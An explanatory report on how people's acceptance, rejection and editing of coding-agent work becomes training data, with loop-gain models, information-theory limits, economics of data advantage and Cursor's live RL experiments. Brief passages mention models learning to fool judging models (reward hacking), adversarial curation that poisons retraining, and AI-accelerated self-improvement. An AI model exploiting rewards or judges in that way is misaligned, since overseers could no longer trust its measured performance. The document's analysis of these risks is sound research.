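# How accepted, rejected and edited AI agent work becomes training data, and how much it improves models

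## What is recorded when people delegate work to an agent, and how it can train a model

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that can read files, edit code and run commands in a software project. People who delegate a task to an agent describe the result they want, let the agent choose the steps and judge its work afterwards. The record of this work includes the request, the agent's actions, the code it proposed and what the person did with that code. Companies that develop models can train later versions on such records. If a later version is better, people may give it more work, which produces more records. The industry calls this loop a data flywheel. It is easiest to study in software engineering, because a computer can easily check much of the work by running the code.

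Most session data is stored on company servers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe *SWE-chat* as the first large public collection. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to log their work publicly. The logs include the users' messages, the agents' tool calls (commands to read a file, change one or run a program) and the resulting code, with each committed line attributed to the person or the agent. The volunteers are early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code, so their habits may not be typical.

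### One session, from request to revert

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop's checkout, each expiring at midnight on a set date. The log begins with this message and the state of the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. Requests alone show what people want from an agent and how much they leave unsaid. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts, against 12.1% for writing new code), a need that benchmarks made of bug fixes don't reflect.

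The agent searches the repository, reads a few files and proposes a diff, a list of lines to add and remove. The log now contains the start of a trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each. Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, documents the fields its product can log: whether a tool call succeeded, how long it ran, the type of any error, the decision to accept or reject an edit, and an identifier that links these events to the prompt that led to them. These logs go to the customer's own monitoring system and omit the text of prompts unless the customer turns it on. They show what a product can record, but not that anyone trains on it. The code-hosting company GitHub does plan to train on such data. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced in March that it would train on interaction data from individual users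 of its Copilot assistant who do not opt out. That data includes the outputs a user accepted or modified, the surrounding code and any thumbs up or down.

A developer who accepts a diff may be approving the change, or may only mean "go on and try it". An "accept" can also come from a configuration setting instead of a person, according to Anthropic's documentation, which attaches a source to every decision.

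Next the agent runs the project's tests, and one fails because the new code compares a time in London with a time in New York. The log gains an error message with a file name and a line number. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls whatever follows an agent's action the "next-state signal", and extracts from it a score for the action and, when available, a hint about how the action should have differed. The failed test provides both. The agent then corrects the comparison and the tests pass, which gives a good score but no hint. The two runs are more useful together because they show a mistake, the evidence of it and a repair that worked.

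The developer now reads the code, keeps most of it and rewrites the function that subtracts the discount, because the agent's version would let a customer combine two codes. That version had passed all the tests. The log then contains two answers to the same request and records which one the developer preferred, information that the tests could not supply.

The next step is the commit, which saves the change to the project's history and shows which of the agent's lines were kept. In the SWE-chat data, 59.4% of agent-written code was committed. Users deleted 29.8%, and either the agent or the user overwrote the remaining tenth or so.

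Two days later, a colleague reverts the commit because the checkout has stopped accepting gift cards. The revert is evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't identify the faulty line. The fault may be in the agent's code, the developer's own function, or older shop code that neither of them touched. To train a model on the revert, a company must also link Monday's agent session to Wednesday's revert and decide how much blame to assign to each step.

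### Explicit, implicit, corrective and mechanical signals

The session contains four kinds of signal, which differ in how hard they are to collect, how soon they are available and how they tend to mislead.

| Signal | Examples | Cost | Delay | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Ratings, accept and reject buttons | The user's attention | Seconds | Few ratings; a click that means "continue" |
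| Implicit | Silence, a rephrased request, code that persists or disappears | No extra effort from the user; someone must interpret the logs | Minutes to months | Silence mistaken for a verdict; code that changes for unrelated reasons |
| Corrective | The user's rewrite | No extra effort from the user | Minutes to hours | A partial fix, or one person's taste |
| Mechanical | Tests, compiler errors | Computing time, and the work of writing tests | Seconds to minutes | Tests that pass wrong code or fail right code |

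Explicit ratings are scarce, but asking for them more often is a poor solution. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that frequent requests make users less satisfied, which is one reason search engines and recommender systems came to rely on implicit signals instead.

Implicit signals are plentiful, but negative ones far outnumber positive ones. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), had a language model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, the model marked 76.6% of the engineers' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Engineers who got what they wanted mostly moved on to the next request. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted or pushed back after 50.2% of prompts.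 Labelling may explain some of the gap between 20% and 50%, since the Qwen team told the model to choose "neutral" whenever a reply was ambiguous.

A user's silence is even harder to use. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but does not copy it. It also notes that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction, so the answers with feedback are a skewed sample. Clear reactions are not always worth learning from either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found users praising chatbots for complying with requests that they should have refused. They also had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, sort each user turn into praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback, and it was right 49.0% of the time. Larger models presumably do better, but any sorting errors end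 up in the training data.

The slowest implicit signal is whether code lasts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses the persistence of the agent's edits as one measure when it tests a new version of its model on live users. Persistence over months is harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged changes and compared human code with agent code in many different ways. Code from agents under human supervision, mostly Copilot, stayed unmodified for longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of this difference but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of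 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Modification also doesn't always mean the code was bad, because people change good code to extend it. A company that rewards persistence in training has to make the same choices of method, and those choices would affect what the model learns.

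A correction carries more information than an acceptance or a rejection. Corrections are also common when counted by session. *SWE-Touch* (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, though some of those changes will have had nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues that edits can be expected to be of reasonable quality because the people who make them need the result, unlike annotators paid to compare answers. It concedes that a user may stop at a partial improvement. The developer in the example fixed the rule about combining codes but not the gift-card fault, if that was in the diff.

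Mechanical checks are the easiest signal to repeat, because a model can trigger them thousands of times without human supervision. Their weakness is that the tests may not match the request. The Qwen team found some tests that checked a feature the instructions never mentioned, and others that required the output to repeat the original programmer's spelling mistake.

### How the records change a model

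A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and training shifts those probabilities by changing the model's internal numbers, called weights. Developers use session data to train models in three main ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce an example, in this case the developer's rewrite y′ of the agent's function y. If x is the request and its context, training raises log π(y′ | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model π gives to the rewrite given x. The method is simple and stable, but it does not push the model away from y, and if y′ is only a partial fix, the model learns the partial fix.

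Preference learning makes approved outputs more likely relative to disapproved ones. Misra and colleagues use a standard version, direct preference optimization, which raises

log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the reference model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training rewards the model for raising the rewrite's probability, relative to the frozen copy, more than the original's. The rewrite only has to be better than the original. The log usually has no second answer to compare, only a reply such as "no, undo that". For those cases, the Qwen team used a variant that needs only a label on each stretch of the agent's work. It makes approved stretches more likely and disapproved stretches less likely.

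In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The reward can come from tests, from a judging model that reads the user's reply, or from the user's rewrite. Misra and colleagues use the edit distance between y and y′, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, as a penalty that the model learns to reduce. An answer that the user leaves unedited has a penalty of zero, so code that a developer never read would get a perfect score.

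A single number leaves out much of the information in a remark like "you should have checked the file first". Wang and colleagues add a hint from the remark to the original prompt, see which words the model favours with the hint, and train it to favour those words without the hint. Only some turns contain a usable hint, but every turn that the judging model scores provides a reward, so they combine hints and rewards.

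### Four uses of session data

These methods can use records as reward or as text to imitate. In the example session, the passing tests and the surviving lines can serve as reward, and the committed code can serve as text to imitate.

The records can also supply realistic tasks. The repository as it stood before the commit, combined with the original request and a set of tests, gives another model the same job to attempt. The Qwen team builds tasks this way from public code changes, and checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the finished code. Session records also include the user's side of the exchange, and researchers have already used SWE-chat to make benchmarks with simulated users. A session that went badly is as useful here as one that went well, because the task is the useful part and the original agent's answer can be discarded. This use is hard to detect from outside,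 because a company could train entirely in simulation, with no live user giving a reward, and still draw its tasks from its customers' records.

Finally, the records can guide changes to the product around the model. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a tool that compared an agent's work before and after a user's correction and wrote itself a reusable instruction to agree on the visual style with the user before building a web page. On the next similar project the agent asked first, although the model's weights had not changed. Records can also inform the choice of model. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 people replayed their own sessions with other agents, and 12 concluded that a smaller and cheaper model would have been enough.

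According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), research and products currently favour changes to memories, skills, tools and the software around the model, because people can inspect and undo such changes. In the example, a saved note that customers may use one code per order would help the same afternoon, whereas retraining might take weeks. A product can therefore improve steadily with use while its model stays unchanged.

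### Data, revenue and research labour

Delegation can speed up AI progress even if no one trains on the records, because developers can spend what customers pay for agents on computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this for the whole economy, in which higher output finances further research. The paper distinguishes this from a technological loop, in which advances in one research sector help others.

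Agents can also do the developer's own research and engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Writers often call this recursive self-improvement, but two researchers at the evaluation organisation METR (2026) complain that the term has had very different definitions.

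A data flywheel uses records of people's work with agents to improve models. Its effect is hard to measure because revenue and the agents' help with research grow at the same time. An agent that sells well gives its maker logs, revenue and a better tool for its own engineers, perhaps all in the same quarter, and any of these could explain a stronger model the following year. They also overlap, since the Qwen team's feedback data came from the company's own engineers at work. One way to separate them is to imagine that the company deleted its logs every night. It would still have the revenue and the agents' help with research, so any progress it lost would be the data's contribution.

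### What evidence of a working loop must show

Showing that session data improved a model requires comparing it with a model that had the same training without that data, on tasks neither had seen. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* distinguishes between keeping an update and showing that it leads to better decisions later. GitHub says that training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. This is relevant, but it is a company's summary without a published comparison, and acceptance rates don't measure whether the code is correct.

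The improvement must then have brought in more or better data. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* suggests that better models could attract more users and so richer signals, which is a plausible conjecture. Usage could also rise because of a price cut, and the additional data may be worse. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, more than in other sessions, but Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether the code was better or users were checking it less. If users were checking less, many of the recorded acceptances carry little information.

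Last, the cycle must have repeated, with the data that the improved model attracted producing a further improvement. One successful round of training on user records is ordinary product development. At least two rounds are needed to compare their gains and tell whether the improvements are growing or shrinking.

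## Theory: when a loop between use and capability compounds or fades

A loop can run for many rounds and still add little if each round's improvement is much smaller than the one before. Suppose a developer improves a coding model's capability by x, on a scale where equal steps count as equal progress. Users then delegate more work to it, which multiplies the supply of usable data by e^(ax), where a measures how strongly data responds to capability. Training on the larger supply raises capability by b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new data supply to the old. That logarithm is ax, so the next gain is abx.

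The product ab is the loop gain, G, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes through the data it attracts. A first gain of x leads to further gains of Gx, G²x and so on. When G is below 1, all the gains, including the first, add up to x/(1 − G), which is 1.43x for G = 0.3 and 10x for G = 0.9.

Suppose b is 1, so that multiplying the data by about 2.7 adds one point of capability. A one-point improvement then brings in 35% more usable data if the loop gain is 0.3, and 146% more if it is 0.9.

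| Loop gain G | Total after 1 further round | After 5 | After 20 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.30x | 1.43x | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| 0.9 | 1.90x | 4.69x | 8.91x | 10x |
| 0.95 | 1.95x | 5.30x | 13.2x | 20x |
| 1.1 | 2.10x | 7.72x | 64.0x | no limit |

A weak loop delivers nearly all of its gain in two or three rounds. A strong loop takes many more, and a small error in measuring its strength can greatly change the predicted total. If each round's gain is 0.9 times the previous round's, the cumulative gain after five rounds is close to what a ratio of 0.95 would give, but the eventual total is only half as large. If a round of collecting data, training and releasing takes three months, twenty rounds take five years.

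When the loop gain G is below 1, the loop can't keep itself going, but it amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere, such as better algorithms or more computing power. If other research adds x in every round, total progress settles at x/(1 − G) per round, so a loop gain of 0.3 would make long-run progress 43% faster than it would be without the loop.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is the logarithm, which means that each doubling of the data improves the model by the same amount, however much data the developer already has. If the data can improve the model only up to a limit, b falls as the model approaches that limit, and so does G. The value of a cannot stay constant forever either, because once every programmer uses the product, usage can grow only if each of them gives it more work. A loop gain measured this year may therefore be a poor predictor of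 next year's.

The model also assumes that each round uses only new data, but real developers keep their old logs. A product with constant use would still accumulate data and might improve even without a loop. Its data would double between the end of the first year and the end of the second, then take two more years to double again. If use rises with capability, data accumulates faster. The stock of data D grows at a rate proportional to D^G, so it rises with time t as t^(1/(1 − G)) instead of t. Capability follows the logarithm of the stock, so it eventually rises 1/(1 − G) times as fast as it would from accumulation alone. This is the same multiplier as before, but here it applies to a process that slows down by itself.

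The small model does not include delay or rising difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both in a model of AI systems that help with AI research. It accounts for the time before an improvement speeds up research, and for a "frontier hardness" that makes further improvement less productive as capability advances. It also allows for part of the potential gain to be lost during testing, training and deployment. All three factors apply to session data. When G is below 1, a long delay does not change the eventual total but postpones it, perhaps until the old records are no longer relevant.

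### Why the signal thins out

"Usable data" hides a further problem, because a better agent may generate more records that each teach less. Information theory measures a yes-or-no outcome by how unpredictable it is. If developers accept a share p of an agent's changes, a single decision carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. At a 50% acceptance rate that is 1 bit. At 95% it is about 0.29 bits. A rejection is then very informative (4.3 bits), but only one decision in twenty is a rejection, and each of the other nineteen carries 0.07 bits. A company whose agent had improved from 50% to 95% would need 3.5 times as many decisions to learn as much from them as before.

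Longer tasks weaken the signal further. Suppose an early assistant received a verdict for every 500 tokens it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), and a later agent works through 100,000 tokens before receiving one. The later agent gets 200 times fewer verdicts per token. Combined with the higher acceptance rate, this reduces the information per token by a factor of about 700. A single verdict at the end also doesn't show which of the agent's many steps deserved the credit.

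These figures are upper limits, since a click that only means "go on" carries less information than H(p). They also assume that people keep delegating the same tasks. People who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which would lower the acceptance rate again. Current agents seem far from running out of rejections, given how often SWE-chat users objected to their work. Rewrites and error messages carry far more than one bit each, so the loss of information as acceptance rises is worst for a company that trains only on accept and reject clicks.

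### Training on a model's own approved outputs

The agent itself wrote most accepted code, so training on that code is close to training a model on its own filtered outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes many repeated rounds of such training. Its example is an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the picked images become training data for the next generator.

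In their model, the user sees K outputs and chooses output x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) stands for how much people like it. When K is large, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r(x)) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the simplest case, outputs are either good or bad, r is one unit higher for good outputs, and the first model produces half of each. The share of good outputs then rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four rounds, with gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points.

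Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version. In each round the average of e^r rises by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance across the model's current outputs and r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. Users can only teach the model something by choosing between outputs of different quality. As the outputs become uniformly good, the variance goes to zero and the guaranteed gain goes with it. With just two grades of output the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so the guaranteed gain at 95% good outputs is about a fifth of what it is at 50%. The thinning of the signal thus appears even when every choice is honest and the developer wastes nothing.

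Because of this multiplication, any output that the first model gave zero probability stays at zero, no matter how often people choose among the others. The loop therefore converges on the best outputs that the first model could produce. This convergence requires a fixed set of preferences, an upper limit on reward, a first model that gives some probability to the best outputs, and retrained models that match their training data perfectly. If the developer mixes in data from a fixed reference source in every round, the average reward still rises above the reference level, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference.

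In principle, that ceiling hardly restricts a language model, which gives almost any text a probability above zero. In practice, nobody will ever see an output with a probability of one in a trillion, so nobody can approve it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much better a model's best attempts can be than its usual ones. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the truth. Its ordinary answers were right 20.2% of the time. Among 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model was most confident in was right only 19.2% of the time. Most of the room for improvement was already in the model's outputs, but picking out the right answers required a judge other than the model.

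The outside judge doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues suppose that a generator mislabels a share p of its examples, and that a verifier keeps each correct example with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. A new model trained on what remains succeeds if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

At this point, correct and wrong examples are equally common in the filtered set. If reviewers keep 95% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, p* is about 0.70, so correct examples can outnumber wrong ones after filtering even when the generator is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If reviewers accept everything without reading it, ψ equals φ and p* drops to 0.5, the same as having no filter.

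The theorem describes a much simpler setting than real code review. It covers one round of training on a two-category task, with simple linear models and unlimited examples. Under those conditions, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at p*. The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. A tired developer who stops reading breaks that assumption, because the errors then come in batches. With finite data and larger models, Feng and colleagues found the same pattern, but the change was gradual. Training on ten million unfiltered answers to the eigenvalue problem, 50 times the generator's original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect checker nearly doubled its accuracy.

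Their experiment with news summaries shows that an expert isn't automatically a good filter. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better ones, selected which to train on. This worked about as well as selecting at random. A judge's usefulness as a filter depends on whether its errors differ from the generator's in the right way, and p* captures this better than the judge's own skill does.

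Both results also depend on users choosing in good faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the retraining loop on small images with an attacker making some of the choices. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. A milder version of this can happen in a coding product without malice, because users who approve plausible but wrong code push the model in the same direction every time.

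### Can constructed tasks replace users?

The substitution argument is that tests, an inexpensive external check on code, can score an agent's work without customers. If an agent attempts constructed tasks overnight and tests score every attempt, the developer gets data from the current version of the model within hours, without needing anyone's permission. Where tests capture most of what people want, a user's approval adds little that the developer could not have produced alone.

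In the small model, suppose usable data is the sum of user records U and constructed tasks S, and users supply a share s of the total. A small percentage rise in U then raises the total by s times that percentage, so the loop gain falls from ab to s·ab. If users supply a tenth of the data, a loop gain of 0.9 falls to 0.09, and an initial improvement grows by about 10% instead of tenfold. The company still improves its model, but mostly with constructed tasks, which would work just as well without customers.

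This calculation treats a user record and a constructed task as interchangeable, which the other side denies. *The Verification Horizon* argues that any automatic check only approximates what a person wants. The Qwen team wants a training signal to be easy to produce at scale, to reflect the user's real intent, and to withstand a model that learns to exploit it. Tests are easy to produce at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but the team says they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Judging models also scale easily and are closer to the intent, but a stronger model learns to fool them. Expert reviewers are reliable but can't keep up with the volume. The team calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because the intent is theirs, and reports gains on its own benchmarks from training on their feedback.

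People also often don't know all their requirements until they see a result that violates one. In the checkout example, a task constructed in advance would probably not have tested combined codes, because the developer thought of that rule only when reading the agent's function.

Real use also shows which tasks people bring to a model. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-2 improved at summarizing when it trained on its own most confident summaries, without an outside judge. They attribute this to the model choosing from a larger pool of articles than its original training set contained, which gave it new inputs to learn from even though the answers were its own. This is indirect evidence that a stream of real requests could help a coding model in the same way.

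Suppose a model can learn things from user records that it cannot learn from constructed tasks, and vice versa, so that capability depends on b₁ log U + b₂ log S. The loop gain is now a·b₁, and no amount of simulation reduces it. The dispute is over which formula is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs by task. The two sources are near substitutes when the task is to fix a bug with a clear failing test, but not when it is to lay out a web page or judge how cautious to be before deleting a file.

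Even where users know something that tests miss, a developer may need less of their data than it seems. A modest sample of requests is enough to learn which tasks are common. The developer can then construct similar tasks and train a judging model on user feedback to score the model's work on them. The developer still needs users for two reasons. First, rare problems appear only with heavy use. A problem that occurs once in a million sessions turns up about once a month in a product with a million sessions a month, but about once in eight years in one with 10,000. Second, the Qwen team holds that no fixed reward stays useful as the model improves, so the judging model has to be updated. If it needs fresh feedback with every release, deployment stays valuable, but if last year's feedback keeps it good enough for years, constructed tasks and the judging model can largely replace new user data.

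### The economics of learning from customers

Economists have mostly studied this loop as a question about competition. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent I and an entrant E that compete on price in every period and learn from the customers they serve. Customers value firm i's product at sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ). Here sᵢ is what the product is worth without any customer data, Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has won the market, and f is a learning curve that eventually goes flat. The entrant wins if and only if

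s_E − s_I ≥ (1 − δ) · [ Σ δʲ f_I(N_I + j) − Σ δʲ f_E(N_E + j) ],

where the sums run over all periods j from 0 onwards and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to the next period relative to the present one. The right-hand side is the incumbent's advantage. It compares what each firm's learning would be worth if that firm won from now on, so a firm with less data but more left to learn can come out ahead.

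Suppose an incumbent's completed learning is worth 10 to customers. An entrant's would be worth 12, but it would need three periods of customers before its data became useful. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the entrant's learning is worth 12 × 0.9³, or 8.7, so the entrant loses unless its basic product is better by about 1.3. With δ = 0.95, its learning is worth 10.3, and it wins with an equally good basic product by selling cheaply at first to get the data.

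In this model, the firm that wins the first period wins every later one, even though the learning curve is flat beyond some point. A company can therefore hold its market because of a data loop that stopped improving the product long ago, so market dominance is poor evidence of a high loop gain. The model isn't meant as evidence of one either, since it assumes that both firms know each other's learning curves and that all customers choose the same firm.

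Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?*, written for a general audience, lists reasons why the advantage is often small. Several are reasons why a or b might be low. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly and then has little left to learn. Data loses value as it ages. Rivals can copy improvements they can see, or train on substitute data. Each user once had to train speech recognition software, until systems trained on existing databases made that mostly unnecessary. Some learning helps only the customer whose data produced it. An agent's notes on one company's coding conventions make it harder for that company to switch, but don't improve the model for anyone else.

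Their counterexamples matter just as much for agents. In self-driving cars, most of the value lies in handling rare events, so going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains. They also quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. He said in 2015 that Google's huge store of calendars and messages was no threat because it contained no negotiations between a software agent and a person. The only way to learn how people respond to an agent was to have an agent write to them. He had a product to promote, but his point applies to any company that has plenty of code but no agent sessions.

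Hagiu and Wright, in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, conclude that in most instances people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". This is compatible with the Qwen team's view on which signal best represents what users want, because Hagiu and Wright are asking whether owning such data keeps rivals out. User feedback could be the best training signal available and still give no lasting lead if every large developer has enough of it.

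*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022) looks at growth instead of rivalry, and finds that the loop compounds at first and fades later. In the short run increasing returns dominate, because data helps a firm grow and a larger firm generates more data. Diminishing returns take over in the long run, since more data adds little to an estimate that is already precise. Fast-improving acceptance rates in a young product therefore wouldn't show whether its loop will last. The long-run result assumes that firms use data to sharpen estimates, which can't get better than perfect. It might not hold for data that helped a firm invent something new.

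### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to quantify AI feedback, covers a different loop. It describes AI progress as a network in which each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If the loops' combined strength exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs such as researchers. If it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing.

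In one loop of this network, more capable AI raises economic output, which generates data, which in turn raises capability. Output can mean the whole economy or one AI company's revenue. The loop's contribution is the elasticity of output to capability times the elasticity of capability to data, which is much the same product as ab. But Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more output yields 1% more new data, and they don't discuss accepted or rejected work specifically. If each record from a better agent carries less information, that assumption is too generous for session data. They don't quantify this loop. They found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and expected economic loops to be slower than the one through research.

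They do calibrate the loop in which AI systems help to improve algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Capability is measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. For the loop to reach 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

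Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). That puts the strength of the research loop at roughly 0.6. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it is a self-assessment made with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably rising. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its co-authors at METR called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

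The estimate still matters for the data flywheel because the strengths of the loops add up in this framework. Suppose the research loop really is at 0.6 and a data loop adds 0.3. The data loop alone would turn a gain of x into 1.43x, and the research loop alone would turn it into 2.5x. Together, their combined strength of 0.9 would turn it into 10x. A company that deleted its logs every night would then get 2.5x instead of 10x, losing three-quarters of its eventual progress. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it.

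## Live experiments: models updated from users' accept and reject decisions

Cursor has published the most direct attempts to train a model on live users' reactions. It described doing so with its autocomplete model in September 2025 and with Composer, its coding agent, in March 2026. In both cases the company releases a version of the model, collects a few hours of reactions, trains on them and releases the next version. Both experiments took place before SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build that November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

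### Cursor Tab and the option of saying nothing

Cursor Tab is an autocomplete model, not an agent. Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Users delegate very little to Tab, but they judge each suggestion within seconds, so it is a good example of training on live decisions.

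Many suggestions fail because nobody could have known what the user was about to do. A better model would fail there too, and the best action is to suggest nothing. To teach this, Cursor assigns a reward to each outcome. In Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

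0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward is 0.15, which is better than the zero for silence. At 20% it is −0.05, so silence is better. The break-even point is 25%. A company that preferred some other threshold t could get it with rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The choice of threshold is a judgement about users, and 25% means that one welcome suggestion makes up for three unwelcome ones. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

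The model never receives p as a number. It learns from individual clicks through a policy gradient, a method that adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is an action (a particular suggestion or none), and π(a | s, θ) is the probability the model with weights θ gives that action. R is the reward, J is its average, E means an average over many cases, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. In words, the developer takes each action the model chose, works out the change in weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages the results.

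An accepted suggestion therefore becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and a rejected one becomes less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If users accept a suggestion four times in ten, the upward weights add up to 3.0 and the downward weights to 1.5, so the model will make it more often. If they accept it two times in ten, the totals are 1.5 and 2.0, so the model will make it less often. Making no suggestion has no weight of its own, but it becomes more likely when a rejected suggestion becomes less likely, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1.

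This design collects no feedback when the model makes no suggestion. Once the model stops making suggestions in some type of situation, users can't show that they would have welcomed one. The method therefore needs some randomness, so that the model occasionally makes a suggestion it would usually withhold.

The formula also works only with on-policy data, because the average is over the actions of the current model. Suppose the old version often suggested logging statements that users rejected, and an update has made these suggestions rare. Training again on the old clicks would keep discouraging suggestions that are already rare, and would give no evidence about what the new version suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it takes the next training step. Jain says that releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows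 at least twelve steps a day. At its average traffic, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle, though the model shows a suggestion for only some of them.

If data goes stale this quickly, old accept and reject decisions add little to this kind of training, and a competitor with as many current users could improve its model as fast. More traffic helps because a larger batch makes each training step less noisy. But random error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so a company needs four times as many users to halve that error.

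Jain contrasts this approach with an older one used by GitHub's Copilot. In 2022 Parth Thakkar examined how Copilot worked and found that it used a logistic regression (a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability) to decide whether to show a suggestion. The regression had 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. This filter didn't change the model that wrote the suggestions. Cursor wanted to change that model, because Tab had already learned a much richer representation of the code than 11 inputs could provide.

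### What a 28% higher accept rate amounts to

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Both figures appear to be relative changes. If so, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main change was that users rejected fewer suggestions. For example, if users accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

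Withholding weak suggestions could by itself explain most of the rise in the accept rate. If Cursor had dropped only the worst 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by 27%. No real filter is that accurate, so the remaining suggestions probably got somewhat better too. They may also have got longer, which the accept rate doesn't measure. Cursor did not publish a comparison with a well-trained filter, or with the same model trained once on a fixed batch of clicks, so it is impossible to tell how much the live updates contributed.

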